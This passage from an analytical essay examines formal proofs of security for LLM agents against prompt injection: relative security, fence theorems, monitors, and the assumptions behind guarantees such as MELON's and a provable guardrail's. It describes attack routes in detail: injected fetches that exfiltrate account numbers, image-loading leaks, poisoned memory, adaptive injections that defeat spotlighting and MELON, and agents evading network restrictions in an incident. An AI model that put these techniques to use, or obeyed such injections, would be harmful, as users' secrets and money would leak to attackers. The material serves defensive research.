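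Dongol avoids both problems with a reference agent. It runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model treats untrusted content only as data, never as instructions. The deployed agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also has every leak that the deployed agent has. The calendar assistant passes, because a genuine request makes the reference agent send the calendar. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, it fails, because no email makes the reference agent do that.

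The idea comes from work on processors, which save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. Attacks such as Spectre recover secrets from the traces that wrong predictions leave. *Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) compares a program run this way with the same program run in order, and looks for leaks that occur only in the first case.

### The definition in symbols

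Every run *t* of an agent has three records. *Sec*(*t*) lists the secrets that the plan reads from trusted sources, *Act*(*t*) lists the untrusted content that the attacker supplied, and *Obs*(*t*) lists what the attacker saw. Two runs *t*₁ and *t*₂ leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

*Sec*(*t*₁) = σ₁, *Sec*(*t*₂) = σ₂, *Act*(*t*₁) = *Act*(*t*₂) and *Obs*(*t*₁) ≠ *Obs*(*t*₂).

In other words, the attacker sent the same emails both times and can tell the two runs apart. Let *O* be the deployed agent with its monitor, and *V* the reference agent with the same monitor. *O* is relatively secure if

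for all runs *t*₁, *t*₂ of *O* that leak (σ₁, σ₂), there are runs *u*₁, *u*₂ of *V* that leak (σ₁, σ₂),

where *u*₁ starts with the same memory and trusted inputs as *t*₁, and *u*₂ with the same as *t*₂. The two reference runs must receive the same emails as each other, but these can differ from the emails that the deployed agent received. This is why a genuine meeting request can stand in for the injection.

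It follows as a theorem that if the reference reveals at most the calendar, whatever emails arrive, then so does a relatively secure deployed agent. A developer can therefore check this limit on the reference, where injections have no effect. If the plan sends nothing to the outside, the reference reveals nothing, and relative security amounts to noninterference.

### What the attacker controls and sees

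PlanTERS represents the language model's response to injections by two functions, and the attacker chooses both. It contains no description of how language models usually behave.

The parser takes a piece of untrusted content and returns either nothing or an instruction, which consists of a tool and a rule for computing the tool's arguments. The rule can use everything in the agent's memory, so an injected call can carry any secret the agent holds. At each step, the oracle decides which item in the model's context it obeys, if any. In the basic version, a model that obeys makes one call and then resumes the plan. If the parser finds no instructions in any untrusted content, the deployed agent behaves exactly like the reference.

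A proof that holds for every parser and every oracle covers models far more susceptible to injection than any the AgentDojo studies tested, and it remains valid when the company changes models. However, the proof requires the oracle to follow a schedule that does not depend on the secrets or the monitor's responses, so it does not cover a model that chooses its next call based on whether the monitor refused the previous one.

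What counts as a leak also depends on what the attacker can observe. Dongol defines three levels:

- An *event-level* attacker sees the calls that the monitor allows on certain tools, such as messages to the attacker's address, with their contents and order.
- A *step-level* attacker also sees when each step happens.
- An *attacker with views* also sees some refused requests, for example through an error message, or sees which source the agent reads.

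An agent can be secure at the step level and still leak at the event level, or the reverse. The event-level definition compares two runs only if the same number of calls reach the attacker between one read and the next, so it can miss a secret that changes the number of messages. The step-level definition compares two runs only if they take the same number of steps and read at the same points. A vendor who cites such a proof therefore needs to say which level it covers.

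### Two agents that summarise an email

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent's plan is to look up her account number, read the email and write the summary, without sending anything to anyone. The agent also has a tool called Fetch, which opens web pages. The email comes from an attacker and instructs the model to open a page on the attacker's server, with the account number in the web address.

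The monitor keeps a set of tools the agent may use and allows a call only if its tool is in the set. Leaky Summariser and Fenced Summariser both start with Inbox and Fetch in the set. The only difference is that Fenced Summariser's monitor has a fence, which removes Fetch from the set when the agent reads untrusted content.

| Step | Leaky Summariser | Fenced Summariser | Reference for Fenced Summariser |
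|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the account number | Looks up the account number | Looks up the account number |
| 2 | Reads the email | Reads the email and loses Fetch | Reads the email and loses Fetch |
| 3 | Requests the attacker's page, and the monitor allows it | Requests the attacker's page, and the monitor denies it | Waits |
| 4 | Produces the summary | Produces the summary | Produces the summary |

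Two runs with the same hostile email, one with account number 1111 and the other with 2222, show that Leaky Summariser fails the definition. The attacker's server receives a different address in each run, so the runs leak this pair of numbers. Leaky Summariser's reference never fetches anything, whatever the email contains, so no two reference runs can leak the same pair. With the fence, the attacker's server receives nothing in either run, so there is no leak for the reference to match.

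### The fence theorem

The example covers one plan and one hostile email. The fence theorem generalises it to every plan. Let *R* be the set of tools that the monitor withdraws when the agent reads untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure at the event level if all of these conditions hold:

- *R* contains every tool that an injected instruction can call.
- No trusted input, such as an approval from the user, gives a tool in *R* back.
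- Each injected instruction that the model obeys is a single call.
- The model obeys on a schedule that does not depend on the secrets or the monitor's responses.
- The run ends or, if it goes on for ever, the model does not keep obeying injections for ever without returning to the plan.

The theorem also assumes that the real software matches the mathematical model, for instance that no call bypasses the monitor.

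The proof compares the deployed agent with the reference as both run and shows that three facts stay true throughout. The two agents have the same position in the plan, memory and context. Their monitors are in the same state. If the context contains anything untrusted, the monitor no longer allows any tool in *R*.

All three facts hold at the start, when the context is empty. When both agents take a step of the plan, they make the same request to monitors in the same state, so they get the same decision. When they read untrusted content, the context is no longer empty, but the read also removes the tools in *R*, so the third fact still holds.

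The remaining case is an injected call. The model can make one only if its context contains untrusted content, and by then the monitor denies every tool the call could use. The denial changes neither the monitor's state nor the agent's memory, and the attacker sees nothing. The reference takes no step, and all three facts still hold.

Every run of the deployed agent therefore has a reference run with the same secrets, emails and observations. If two runs of the deployed agent leak something, the corresponding reference runs leak it too.

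An assistant that works through an inbox eventually needs its tools back. An agent called Stale Loop regains its sending tool when the user's next report arrives, while the previous hostile email is still in the model's context. The model can then obey the old email and send the new report to the attacker. A session fence prevents this by restoring tools only when the model starts a new session with an empty context. Dongol proves that, under the other conditions above, this works for every plan, even on runs that never end.

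The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent is still useful. If the fence covers the mail tool, the email assistant can't send its summary to the manager. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference runs under the same fence and can't send the summary either. Dongol equates the fence with FIDES's trusted-action policy when one label covers the whole context, so the utility that Costa and colleagues measured for the plain loop with policies on gives a rough idea of how much usefulness is lost.

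A narrower restriction may leave the agent more useful. In a model of a different attack, Dongol treats mail to each recipient as a separate tool and withdraws every tool except mail to the person the user named. With the same arrangement, the email assistant could still write to the manager. But the first condition would then exclude injections that send mail to the manager, so the theorem would not cover an injected call that sends the manager a false message.

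### Verdicts on fences, budgets and approvals

One successful attack is enough to show that an agent leaks, but "secure" can mean that it resists anything from one hostile email to every hostile email. When Dongol lists an agent as secure without qualification, he means only that it withstands the attack in the example. The table gives the scope of each secure verdict.

| Agent | Defence | Verdict | Attacks that a secure verdict covers |
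|---|---|---|---|
| Early Fence | Plan gives up the sending tool before the first untrusted read | Secure | All single-call injections |
| Late Fence | Plan gives it up after reading the email and a secret | Leaks | |
| Budget First | One message allowed, which the plan sends before the read | Secure | All injections that try to send a message |
| Budget Race | One message allowed, still unspent at the read | Leaks | |
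| Tool Approval | User approves the next message, whatever it contains | Leaks | |
| Call Approval | User approves the exact message | Secure at the event level, leaks at the step level | All injections that try to send a message, if the model doesn't obey for ever |
| Allow-List | Fetch works only for one newsletter's address | Secure | Two particular emails |
| Untagged Dual LLM | Quarantined model reads the email | Leaks | |
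| Tagged Dual LLM | The same, and the monitor refuses to send private values | Secure | All behaviours of the quarantined model |
| Tagged Branch | The same tags, but the plan branches on the answer | Leaks | |

The timing of a fence is easy to get wrong. The agent Late Fence reads an email, then a secret, and then gives up its sending tool, so an injection in the email can make it send the secret before the tool is gone. Another agent, Middle Fence, gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret. An injection can still make it send data from an earlier session, which may remain in its memory. On a processor, a barrier just before the vulnerable instruction is enough because the instruction is already in the program, but an injection adds a new call, which can come at any point after the model reads the injection.

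In Budget Race, the monitor allows one outgoing message per run. The plan is to use it for the calendar, but the model obeys an injection first and sends the reset code. The budget limits the number of messages but doesn't control which message is sent. Budget First is safe with the same monitor because its plan sends the calendar before reading any email.

Approving a tool amounts to giving the agent a budget of one, so an injection can use up the approval. Approving the exact text is much better at the event level, where Dongol proves that every approved reply eventually goes out and nothing else does. But an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply.

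Allow-List shows that an agent can be proved secure and still leak a secret. The agent may fetch a newsletter's page and nothing else. Dongol proves it secure against an email that asks for the attacker's page and another that asks for the newsletter's. But a third email could ask for the newsletter's page if the secret is 0 and for the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor would allow the first request and deny the second, so an attacker who sees whether the fetch happened learns whether the secret is 0. The event-level definition doesn't cover this leak because the number of calls differs between the two runs.

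Comparing the three agents with quarantined models distinguishes two ways untrusted content can do harm. In Untagged Dual LLM, the plan gives the user's private notes and an outsider's email to a quarantined model, which writes a reply that the plan sends to the outsider. The quarantined model has no tools, so an injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the model quote the notes in the reply.

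Tagged Dual LLM marks a value as private if any of its sources is private, much as FIDES does, and refuses to send private values. No behaviour of the quarantined model can defeat this rule. But every reply draws on the notes, so the monitor refuses legitimate replies too, and the agent is secure because it never sends anything. If the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, the agent still leaks private data.

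Tagged Branch has the two-branch leak from the previous section, but here the attacker chooses which secret controls the branch. The plan sends the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, and an injection can make that answer depend on the private notes. Both numbers are public constants, so both calls pass the tag check. The tags follow CaMeL's normal mode, and Dongol did not model the stricter mode, which is meant to prevent such leaks.

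He also considers a more powerful injection, where an obeyed instruction is a short program instead of one call. In Poisoned Variable, the plan reads an email and sends it back to its author. The injected program makes no calls and only replaces the stored email with a secret, which the plan then sends. A fence on other tools doesn't stop this, because the plan itself makes the call that leaks the secret. Running the injected program in a sandbox that discards its changes prevents the leak. The fence theorem extends to sandboxed programs if the fence covers the sources they can read as well as the tools they can call.

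From these results, Dongol draws six rules for monitors, each valid only under the assumptions of the case behind it:

1. Withdraw tools no later than the first untrusted read.
2. Control reads as well as calls, since an injected program can reveal a secret by choosing which of the attacker's web pages to read.
3. Ask the user to approve exact calls instead of tools, which protects only at the event level.
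4. Use up any budget before untrusted content arrives.
5. Give tools back only when the model starts a fresh session.
6. Make sure that refusals don't reveal the arguments of the refused call.

### Turning a disproof into a test

To prove that an agent leaks, Dongol first gives two runs with the same attacker input but different secrets, in which the attacker sees different things. He then shows that no two reference runs with those secrets and equal inputs can look different to the attacker. The first two runs can be used as a test because they specify the secrets, the hostile input and the observation that distinguishes the runs. For Leaky Summariser, a tester can create two accounts with different numbers, put the same email in both inboxes and compare the outgoing requests.

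This kind of test can detect leaks that AgentSecBench's search for an exact string would miss, because the two runs differ even if the model paraphrases or encodes the secret. But real models are random, so two runs may also differ when nothing has leaked. A tester can remove this randomness by replacing the model with a script that makes the injected call at the step the disproof specifies. The test then establishes whether the real monitor stops the call, though not how often the model would obey the injection. It also avoids the hundreds of attempts that Nasr and colleagues' search used to find a persuasive wording.

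A second paper by Dongol, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), applies his definitions to recorded behaviour from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard an account with an access code and try to break into each other's accounts. An 18-character input had broken 43 of the 77 otherwise working defences on which players tried it. Dongol put an invented secret record behind each of the 43 and replayed the model's stored answers with a script. The input obtained all 43 records when the model decided who had given the right access code, but none when an ordinary program compared the input with that code. He selected the 43 because the attack had worked on them, so the replay demonstrates a fault and its repair but does not provide a success rate. Attackers in the game also type directly to the model, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents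 that read email.

### AI-written proofs and the checker

The Isabelle development for PlanTERS has about 31,600 lines in 89 files. It builds on a library by Popescu and Wright (2024), also called *Relative Security*, which contains the general definitions and proof methods for finite and infinite runs.

Dongol produced the Isabelle theorems and proofs with the help of Claude Code, running Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Isabelle's check fails if any step is false, so the reader doesn't have to trust the AI's reasoning. In an ordinary mathematical paper, the AI's help would be a reason for suspicion, because language models can write convincing arguments that contain a false step.

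In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce three Isabelle developments about a type-printing algorithm, without writing any Isabelle themselves. They describe the model as capable "although not logically infallible".

A reader does need to confirm that the proof is complete. Isabelle's "sorry" command lets an author skip a proof and treat the result as proved. Dongol reports that the development for his second paper, which shares its agent part with PlanTERS, contains no skipped proofs. The proof assistant Lean has the same command. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses Lean to verify a defence for agents' long-term memory, notes that a skipped proof produces only a warning, so the reader has to check a separate list of the axioms each theorem depends on.

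The checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what its author thinks it means. For example, the simplest version of relative security considers only runs that end. An assistant that loops forever has no such runs, so the statement "every leak in a finished run is also a leak of the reference" is true of it, however badly it leaks. Isabelle would accept a proof of this statement. Dongol avoids this problem by applying the version for infinite runs to loops.

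Someone therefore has to compare the formal definitions with the intended ones. The PlanTERS paper reports such a comparison for each of its definitions and theorems. *PerMIT* also relies on a written argument, which no program has checked, that its Lean model matches the system described in the paper. When AI writes the proofs, reviewers should spend most of their time on these definitions and theorem statements.

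### Disputes that no checker can settle

A definition may match its author's intent exactly and still be wrong for a company. Suppose an agent is meant to read one guess at a four-digit PIN from an email and reply whether it is right, but an injection makes it send the PIN itself. Under the reference behavior, one email tells the attacker only whether one of 10,000 possible PINs is correct, so the injection is clearly a serious attack.

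Relative security accepts the PIN attack because, for any two PINs, guessing one of them makes the reference answer differently, and the definition requires nothing more. Dongol recognises this and defines a stricter version, *uniform* relative security, in which the choice of the reference's emails can't depend on the secrets. This version rejects the attack, and agents that satisfy the fence theorem meet the stricter definition.

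An agent can also lose relative security when a company tightens its rules. For example, a plan may send a secret to an outsider by design, while an injection reveals the same secret through a web fetch. The agent is relatively secure because the reference has the same leak. If the company then withdraws the sending tool but forgets the fetch tool, the reference no longer leaks and the agent fails, even though the attacker learns no more than before.

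More importantly for buyers, PlanTERS covers only leaks. In a model of one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, an injection in a bill makes the agent pay the attacker as well as the biller. The attacker learns nothing new from the payment, so it satisfies relative security. Dongol's second paper therefore adds *relative integrity*. If untrusted content can change what the agent does, the reference must be able to produce the same sequence of trusted inputs and actions as the agent, given some content from an attacker. The second payment violates this requirement because the reference pays only once.

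Yet relative integrity allows an injection that replaces the payee on an invoice with the attacker. The reference pays whoever the invoice names, so the attacker could have got the same payment by putting their own name in the payee field. On this view, the fault is in the plan, which uses the invoice's payee without checking it. A company would need a separate rule about payees to prevent this fraud.

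The Tensor Trust replay passes both tests because the reference already confirms whether a guess at a code is right, and a user with the right code would receive the same record. Dongol introduces a third property, *relative robustness*, to catch such cases. It requires relative integrity and also requires the reference runs that match a leak to reproduce the agent's actions. The replay fails this test because no single input obtains all 43 records from the reference.

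| Case | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced Summariser | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Extra payment in the banking task | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Allow-List | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Untagged Dual LLM | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Tensor Trust replay | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Status Page | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

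Robustness can be too strict, and Dongol gives the last row as an example. Status Page posts a secret report on a public page whenever it receives an empty email, and an injection makes it send the same report directly to the attacker. The attacker could have read the report anyway, and could have caused an identical message with a different email, but not in the same run.

Isabelle has verified every entry in the table except the Tensor Trust replay, which a script checks. The results differ between columns because each column addresses a different question, and a company has to decide which one matches the harm it wants to prevent.

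The choice makes no difference for a full fence, because Dongol extends the fence theorem to integrity and robustness under the same conditions. But in the banking task, a fence on the payment tool also prevents the agent from paying the legitimate bill. A list of permitted payees allows that payment and blocks payments to anyone else, but an injection can still make the agent pay a biller on the list twice.

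## The assumptions behind a proof

A company can choose the right definition of security, and Isabelle can verify every step of the proof, and the product may still fail. The causes fall into four groups, shown here for the email assistant:

- *Runtime.* The chat window loads images automatically, so a web request goes out without passing through the monitor.
- *Policy and labels.* The mail system marks a colleague's forwarded message as trusted, although an outsider wrote the text.
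- *Scope.* A hostile email makes the assistant delete the user's files, which leaks nothing.
- *Model behaviour.* The proof assumes that the model ignores text between certain marks, but the model sometimes obeys it.

### Seven conditions on the running software

Dongol's theorems apply only to software that meets seven conditions. The table pairs each condition with a common product feature that breaks it. Some of the features are his examples, and the others are ordinary design choices.

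| Condition | What must be true | A feature that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change steps | The model rewrites the plan after an error |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks each tool call and each read of outside content separately, and the model has no way around it | A built-in browser opens pages without asking the monitor |
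| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read | The application adds the newest emails to every prompt |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | An automatic reply tells the sender that the assistant was not allowed to attach a file |
| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps | The chat window loads images in the assistant's answers |
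| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content | Sessions share a long-term memory |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to the sources that the plan treats as trusted | The calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

Image loading would defeat even Fenced Summariser, which loses its Fetch tool when it reads an email. Suppose a hostile email gets the model to put an image in the summary, with the user's account number in the image's web address. The chat window requests that address, and the attacker's server receives the number. The agent never called Fetch, so there was no call for the monitor to deny. The theorem is still true, because it assumes that showing the user an answer has no effect the attacker can see.

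Memory shared between sessions defeats a session fence, which restores the agent's tools in a new session on the assumption that the context starts empty. If a memory feature copies a hostile instruction from an earlier session into the new context, the model has the instruction and the tools at the same time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app that combined planted memories with invisible images.

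A fence takes effect when the agent asks to read something untrusted. If the application adds emails to the prompt in advance, the agent never makes that request, so the fence never takes effect and the model starts work with any hostile email in its context and all its tools available.

Dongol's Permission Probe shows why refusals have to be hidden from the attacker. A private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, and an injection makes the language model call that tool. If the attacker can't see the tool or the refusal, the agent is secure against every attack in the formal model. But if an error message reveals which tool the monitor refused, the attacker learns the setting.

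A company can't establish security by checking such features one at a time. Dongol points out that Leaky Summariser is secure with only its mail tool, because it can't send anything out, and with only Fetch, because it never reads a hostile email. With both tools, it leaks. Two teams could therefore make an agent vulnerable by each adding a feature that is harmless on its own.

AgentDojo's own software executes every tool call and can check each one first, so two of the seven conditions, complete mediation and mediated reads, hold automatically there. A defence's high score on AgentDojo is therefore no evidence that they hold in the vendor's product.

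### Policies, labels and unclear requests

A monitor enforces whatever policy it has, so somebody has to supply the right one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assigns this job to an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer, and rules out letting outside content widen the agent's permissions. This works fairly well on a phone, where the developer of a map app, for example, knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent has no fixed purpose, so its policy has to follow from whatever the user has just typed.

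Some requests don't determine a policy. Suppose the user writes "deal with my inbox". A policy that allows only reading would prevent most of the work. If the policy allows replies to anyone who has written, the assistant can reply to the attacker, who has also written. If it allows mail only to colleagues, the assistant can't answer a customer. A proof could show that the monitor enforces any of these policies, but none of them is clearly what the user meant. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, agents also tended to be easier to attack when requests left details open, so a policy is often hardest to write for the requests where the agent most needs one.

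Ideally, the formal policy and the natural-language instructions would agree on whether to authorise each action, in every state the agent can reach. No program can check this directly, because the instructions are ambiguous. "Do not share sensitive data" gives a monitor nothing to compute until someone defines "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* divides the work that remains into three open problems:

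- Fix what such words mean in a particular deployment.
- Restrict the form of the instructions and policies enough to make a comparison between them reliable.
- Limit how far an automatically generated policy can depart from the instructions.

In the meantime, systems that generate policies, such as Progent, typically have a language model write them, without validating the result.

FIDES's theorem assumes that every label is correct. Someone has to decide, for each field of each tool result, whether an outsider could have written it, so there are many places to make a mistake. Suppose a mail tool labels everything from colleagues as trusted, and a colleague forwards an outsider's email. The outsider's text now has a trusted label, so the planner could read it, obey it and make a payment without the monitor blocking it. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this case because the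 label is wrong.

Labelling too much data as untrusted or secret blocks legitimate work, though it doesn't cause a leak. This can happen even when nobody makes a mistake, because the model's output carries the restrictions on everything it has read. In a long session, nearly every result may end up with nearly every restriction, a problem known as label explosion. One remedy is to relax the labels on signed documents, but a signature only establishes who sent a document. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's account may be able to send properly signed invoices.

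A single label may also be too coarse for the decision. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, when the invoice contains a line telling the agent to pay account C. Its rule lets the amount come from the invoice but requires the recipient to come from the user. Whoever wrote the invoice can therefore inflate the amount, but a stricter policy that required trusted sources for both would block the payment the user wanted.

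PROVISO uses a trained controller to compare the proposed action with an alternative, rather than enforcing this rule directly. The controller is trained on the outcomes of choices between such actions. Yan and colleagues can measure how well it protects an agent, but a theorem about enforcing the rule would not apply to it.

The safest policy is to deny every call. If the attacker can't see refusals, they see nothing in any run, so in the previous section's notation, *Obs*(*t*₁) = *Obs*(*t*₂) for every pair of runs. No pair leaks anything, so the agent is relatively secure for every plan and every hostile email, and it even satisfies noninterference. But it can't open the mailbox or send the summary. A vendor could truthfully advertise this proof, so a buyer also needs to know the benign utility of the same agent under the same policy.

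### Harms outside the theorem

PlanTERS covers leaks through prompt injection in agents that fix their plan before they read untrusted content. Dongol excludes injections that make an agent do harm without leaking anything, such as deleting files or making the extra payment in the banking example. Costa and colleagues mention another injection of this kind, in which an attacker raises the company's costs by making the agent take unnecessary turns or use expensive tools.

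False content can cause harm even when the agent makes only the tool calls the user wanted. The agent might read a hostile email and report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the user might then send the money herself. Separating instructions from data would not fully solve this problem, because an agent that obeys no outside instructions can still copy a false account number into a payment.

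The theorems also do not cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as search engines, database lookups and many web services. In PlanTERS, a tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and outside content arrives through separate reads. If an attacker runs a search engine, the agent's query may reveal some of the user's data, and the attacker could then adapt an injection in the reply to what the query disclosed.

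An attack can also reach the agent before it reads any email, through tool descriptions, the short texts that tell the model what each tool does. Dongol leaves out such attacks, and so do Costa and colleagues. If a company installs a third-party tool with a hostile instruction in its description, the planner receives that instruction as trusted text, so it doesn't trigger the fence.

The planner may also misread an honest request. If the user has two managers called Anna, the plan may send the summary to the wrong one. The reference agent runs the same plan and makes the same mistake, so this does not violate relative security. FIDES has a similar limit. Costa and colleagues note that language models make mistakes with consequences like those of an attack even when all their data is trusted.

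PlanTERS also analyses one agent at a time. Suppose one agent reads outside mail and sends summaries to a second agent that makes payments. If the second agent's monitor treats messages from the first as trusted, an outsider's text can reach the second agent marked as trusted. Separate proofs for each agent would not reveal this unless someone checked that the first agent's output met the second's condition on trusted channels.

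The broadest exclusion is probably agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, as in the ordinary agent loop. Dongol's definition compares an agent's behavior with a plan fixed in advance, so it can't be applied to agents without one. FIDES does cover the ordinary loop, but its theorem allows the leak through a choice between two calls. A company that wants the stronger property therefore has to restrict how its agent plans.

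### Guarantees that depend on the model

A proof can show that some defences are secure if the language model behaves in a certain way, but someone still has to find out whether it does.

Spotlighting is the simplest case. In PlanTERS, the attacker chooses the parser, the function that determines which texts the model treats as instructions. Suppose that *parse* recognises a plain hostile email as an instruction, and that spotlighting replaces every untrusted text *v* with *mark*(*v*). The attacker can choose a new parser that first undoes the marking:

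*parse*′(*w*) = *parse*(*mark*⁻¹(*w*)).

Applied to *mark*(*v*), this gives *parse*(*v*), so the model obeys the email as before. The argument works for any marking under which different texts stay distinct. Dongol therefore proves that an agent protected only by spotlighting leaks for every such marking, and that it is secure if the model ignores instructions in marked text. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues broke spotlighting in up to 99% of cases on some models. This suggests that real models often follow those instructions.

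A sanitiser rewrites untrusted content before the model reads it. Let σ(*v*) be the rewritten text. Dongol shows that an agent is relatively secure for every plan and every monitor if

*parse*(σ(*v*)) = nothing, for every *v*.

The proof assumes that text rewritten by the sanitiser never contains anything the model would treat as an instruction. If this holds, the deployed agent takes exactly the same steps as the reference. Whether it holds depends on both the sanitiser and the model, since no sanitiser can meet the condition for a model that treats every text as an instruction.

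The condition is plausible if the sanitiser lets through only dates, numbers or true-or-false answers, because such values have little room for an instruction. It is much less certain if the sanitiser is another language model that passes on free text, like the one Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested. That sanitiser got a perfect score on AgentDojo, but the benchmark uses a fixed set of injections, so we don't know whether it would work against every *v*.

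The theorem doesn't improve on that evidence. If an agent departs from the reference only when an instruction survives the sanitiser, then

P(agent departs from reference) ≤ P(an instruction survives).

If a test supports an upper bound of 0.5% on the right-hand side, the theorem gives the same bound for the agent, but only for attacks from the same source as the test cases. Like the benchmark scores, the bound does not cover an attacker who searches for injections that survive.

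#### What MELON's premise covers

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, call their defence "provable" in the title. It rests on an observation about hijacked agents, which is that the next action depends mainly on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. Let *a* be the next action, *u* the user's request, *h* the agent's earlier actions and *o*′ the tool results, including the injection. The premise for a successful attack is

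P(*a* | *u*, *h*, *o*′) ≈ P(*a* | *o*′).

In a normal run, by contrast, removing the user's request should make the agent's action much less likely, so MELON looks for matching tool calls in a second run without the request. It stores all the calls from that run because the model may reach the attacker's task sooner when it has no user task. An embedding model converts each call into a list of numbers, and MELON raises an alarm if a call in the original run is similar enough to any stored call.

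MELON catches an attack only if the hijacked action depends little on the user's request, the model makes a similar call in the second run, and the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. Whether these conditions hold depends on the particular model and attack, and a tester can only find out by measuring. In the abstract of the conference version, Zhu and colleagues also describe the approach as built on an observation.

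MELON, combined with a prompt-level defence, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0.32% with GPT-4o. But Nasr and colleagues later defeated it with injections that took effect only in the original run. Such attacks break the premise that a hijacked action does not depend on the user's request.

The premise also seems doubtful for a bill that contains the attacker's account number but no instruction. The agent pays because the user asked it to, so the second run would probably contain no payment for MELON to match. Conversely, MELON may treat work the user requested as an attack if the model carries out the items of a legitimate to-do list in both runs.

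#### What the guardrail's theorem covers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, do prove a theorem, and they treat the language model itself as the adversary. The agent has to express each action as a structured record *j*, such as a transfer of 200. Ordinary code translates the record into a logical formula ⟦*j*⟧, and a solver checks whether

*s* ∧ ⟦*j*⟧ ∧ Φ

can be true, where *s* is the current state and Φ the set of safety rules that people have written. If the formula contradicts itself, the system blocks the action.

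The proof is by induction on actions. The initial state satisfies the rules. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and an allowed action leads to a state that the solver has found to be consistent with the rules, so every state the system reaches satisfies them. The proof also assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the model cannot alter the rules or the recorded state. It further assumes "structured intent fidelity", meaning that the real action does what the formula describes and has no other effects.

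The check is reliable only if the formula determines everything about the next state that the rules mention. If the translation left out the amount of a transfer, for example, the solver could satisfy the formula by supposing the amount was zero, and the system would approve a transfer of any size.

Despite its name, the assumption is mostly about software rather than the model's honesty, because the system takes the details from the proposed action and does not trust any proof the model supplies. A company can check the translation by hand when the tools are few and simple, but checking is much harder for a tool that runs arbitrary commands. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translating open-ended intentions into formal terms is unsolved.

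Wu and colleagues state that their verifier establishes only "the absence of violations against explicitly defined axioms". In their payment example, one rule limits the day's total transfers to 500, and another prevents an agent with low privileges from changing the limit. If the agent tries three transfers of 200, the system blocks the third. But neither rule restricts the recipient, so the agent could send 400 to an attacker in a single transfer.

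The paper reports no successful attacks in two small scenarios, one with payments and one with confidential company data, and describes these tests as illustrations rather than statistical evidence. For actions that meet the assumptions, the theorem already rules out successful attacks. The tests are more useful for checking the translation and the code, but two scenarios exercise only a small part of either.

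### Checking assumptions instead of attacks

A sceptic might conclude that a proof with this many assumptions is worth little. On this view, if an attacker can get in through an image, a shared memory or a badly labelled email, the company still has to guard against all three, and the theorem has only replaced the problem of stopping injections with the problem of making sure its assumptions hold.

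But it has moved the problem somewhere easier to inspect. The conditions on the software form a short list, and an engineer can work out how to check each one:

- For complete mediation, compare the tools that the agent can call with those that pass through the monitor, then look for network requests that the monitor never logged.
- For fresh sessions, plant a harmless marker in one session and search for its effects in the next.
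- For limited observation, have the agent display an image hosted on a test server and see whether the server receives a request.
- For trusted channels, list everyone who can write to each source that the plan trusts.

The company can repeat these checks with every release and set up alerts for some of the failures. An engineer who has confirmed six of the seven conditions knows which one is left. Nobody can draw up a similar list of untried attacks, so a tester who has tried 800 injections without success still doesn't know which others might work.

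According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, written policies let a reviewer trace each decision to a rule and check the rules against a specification. Another advantage is that narrowing the set of permitted actions can't allow anything that was previously forbidden, as long as the enforcement doesn't change. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, since the new version might follow instructions in an email that the old one ignored.

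Dongol found that an agent can lose relative security when a company tightens its rules. That is consistent with the previous point, because the agent in his example gains no new abilities.

Audits can also miss things, especially when one permitted service can reach another. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents got around network restrictions through a shared package service that made outside requests on their behalf. Inspecting only the agents' direct connections would not have found this route. A proof's list of conditions may also omit a channel through which data can leave.

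The reply to the sceptic is therefore strongest for the runtime conditions. Reviewers can inspect labels and policies too, but they need to judge what the user and the company intended. An assumption that the model honours certain marks can go on the same list, but reviewers can't check it by reading the code. The company has to test it by attacking the model, and a failed attack doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

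## Evidence from deployed agents

We have to look at real use to learn how often outsiders plant injections, what they want, and which controls fail in finished products. A company can't learn from a proof whether anyone will attack its agent, even if it has checked every assumption behind the proof. It can't learn this from a benchmark either, because the tester supplies the attacks.

### Injections on public web pages

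An April 23 post on Google's security blog (2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. Google's researchers first searched for typical injection phrases. They then used Gemini to classify each phrase as out of place or as belonging on the page, for example in an article about prompt injection, and finally checked the results by hand.

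Many of the injections Google found were fairly harmless. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others played pranks or promoted their businesses. One tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and Google saw little sign of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

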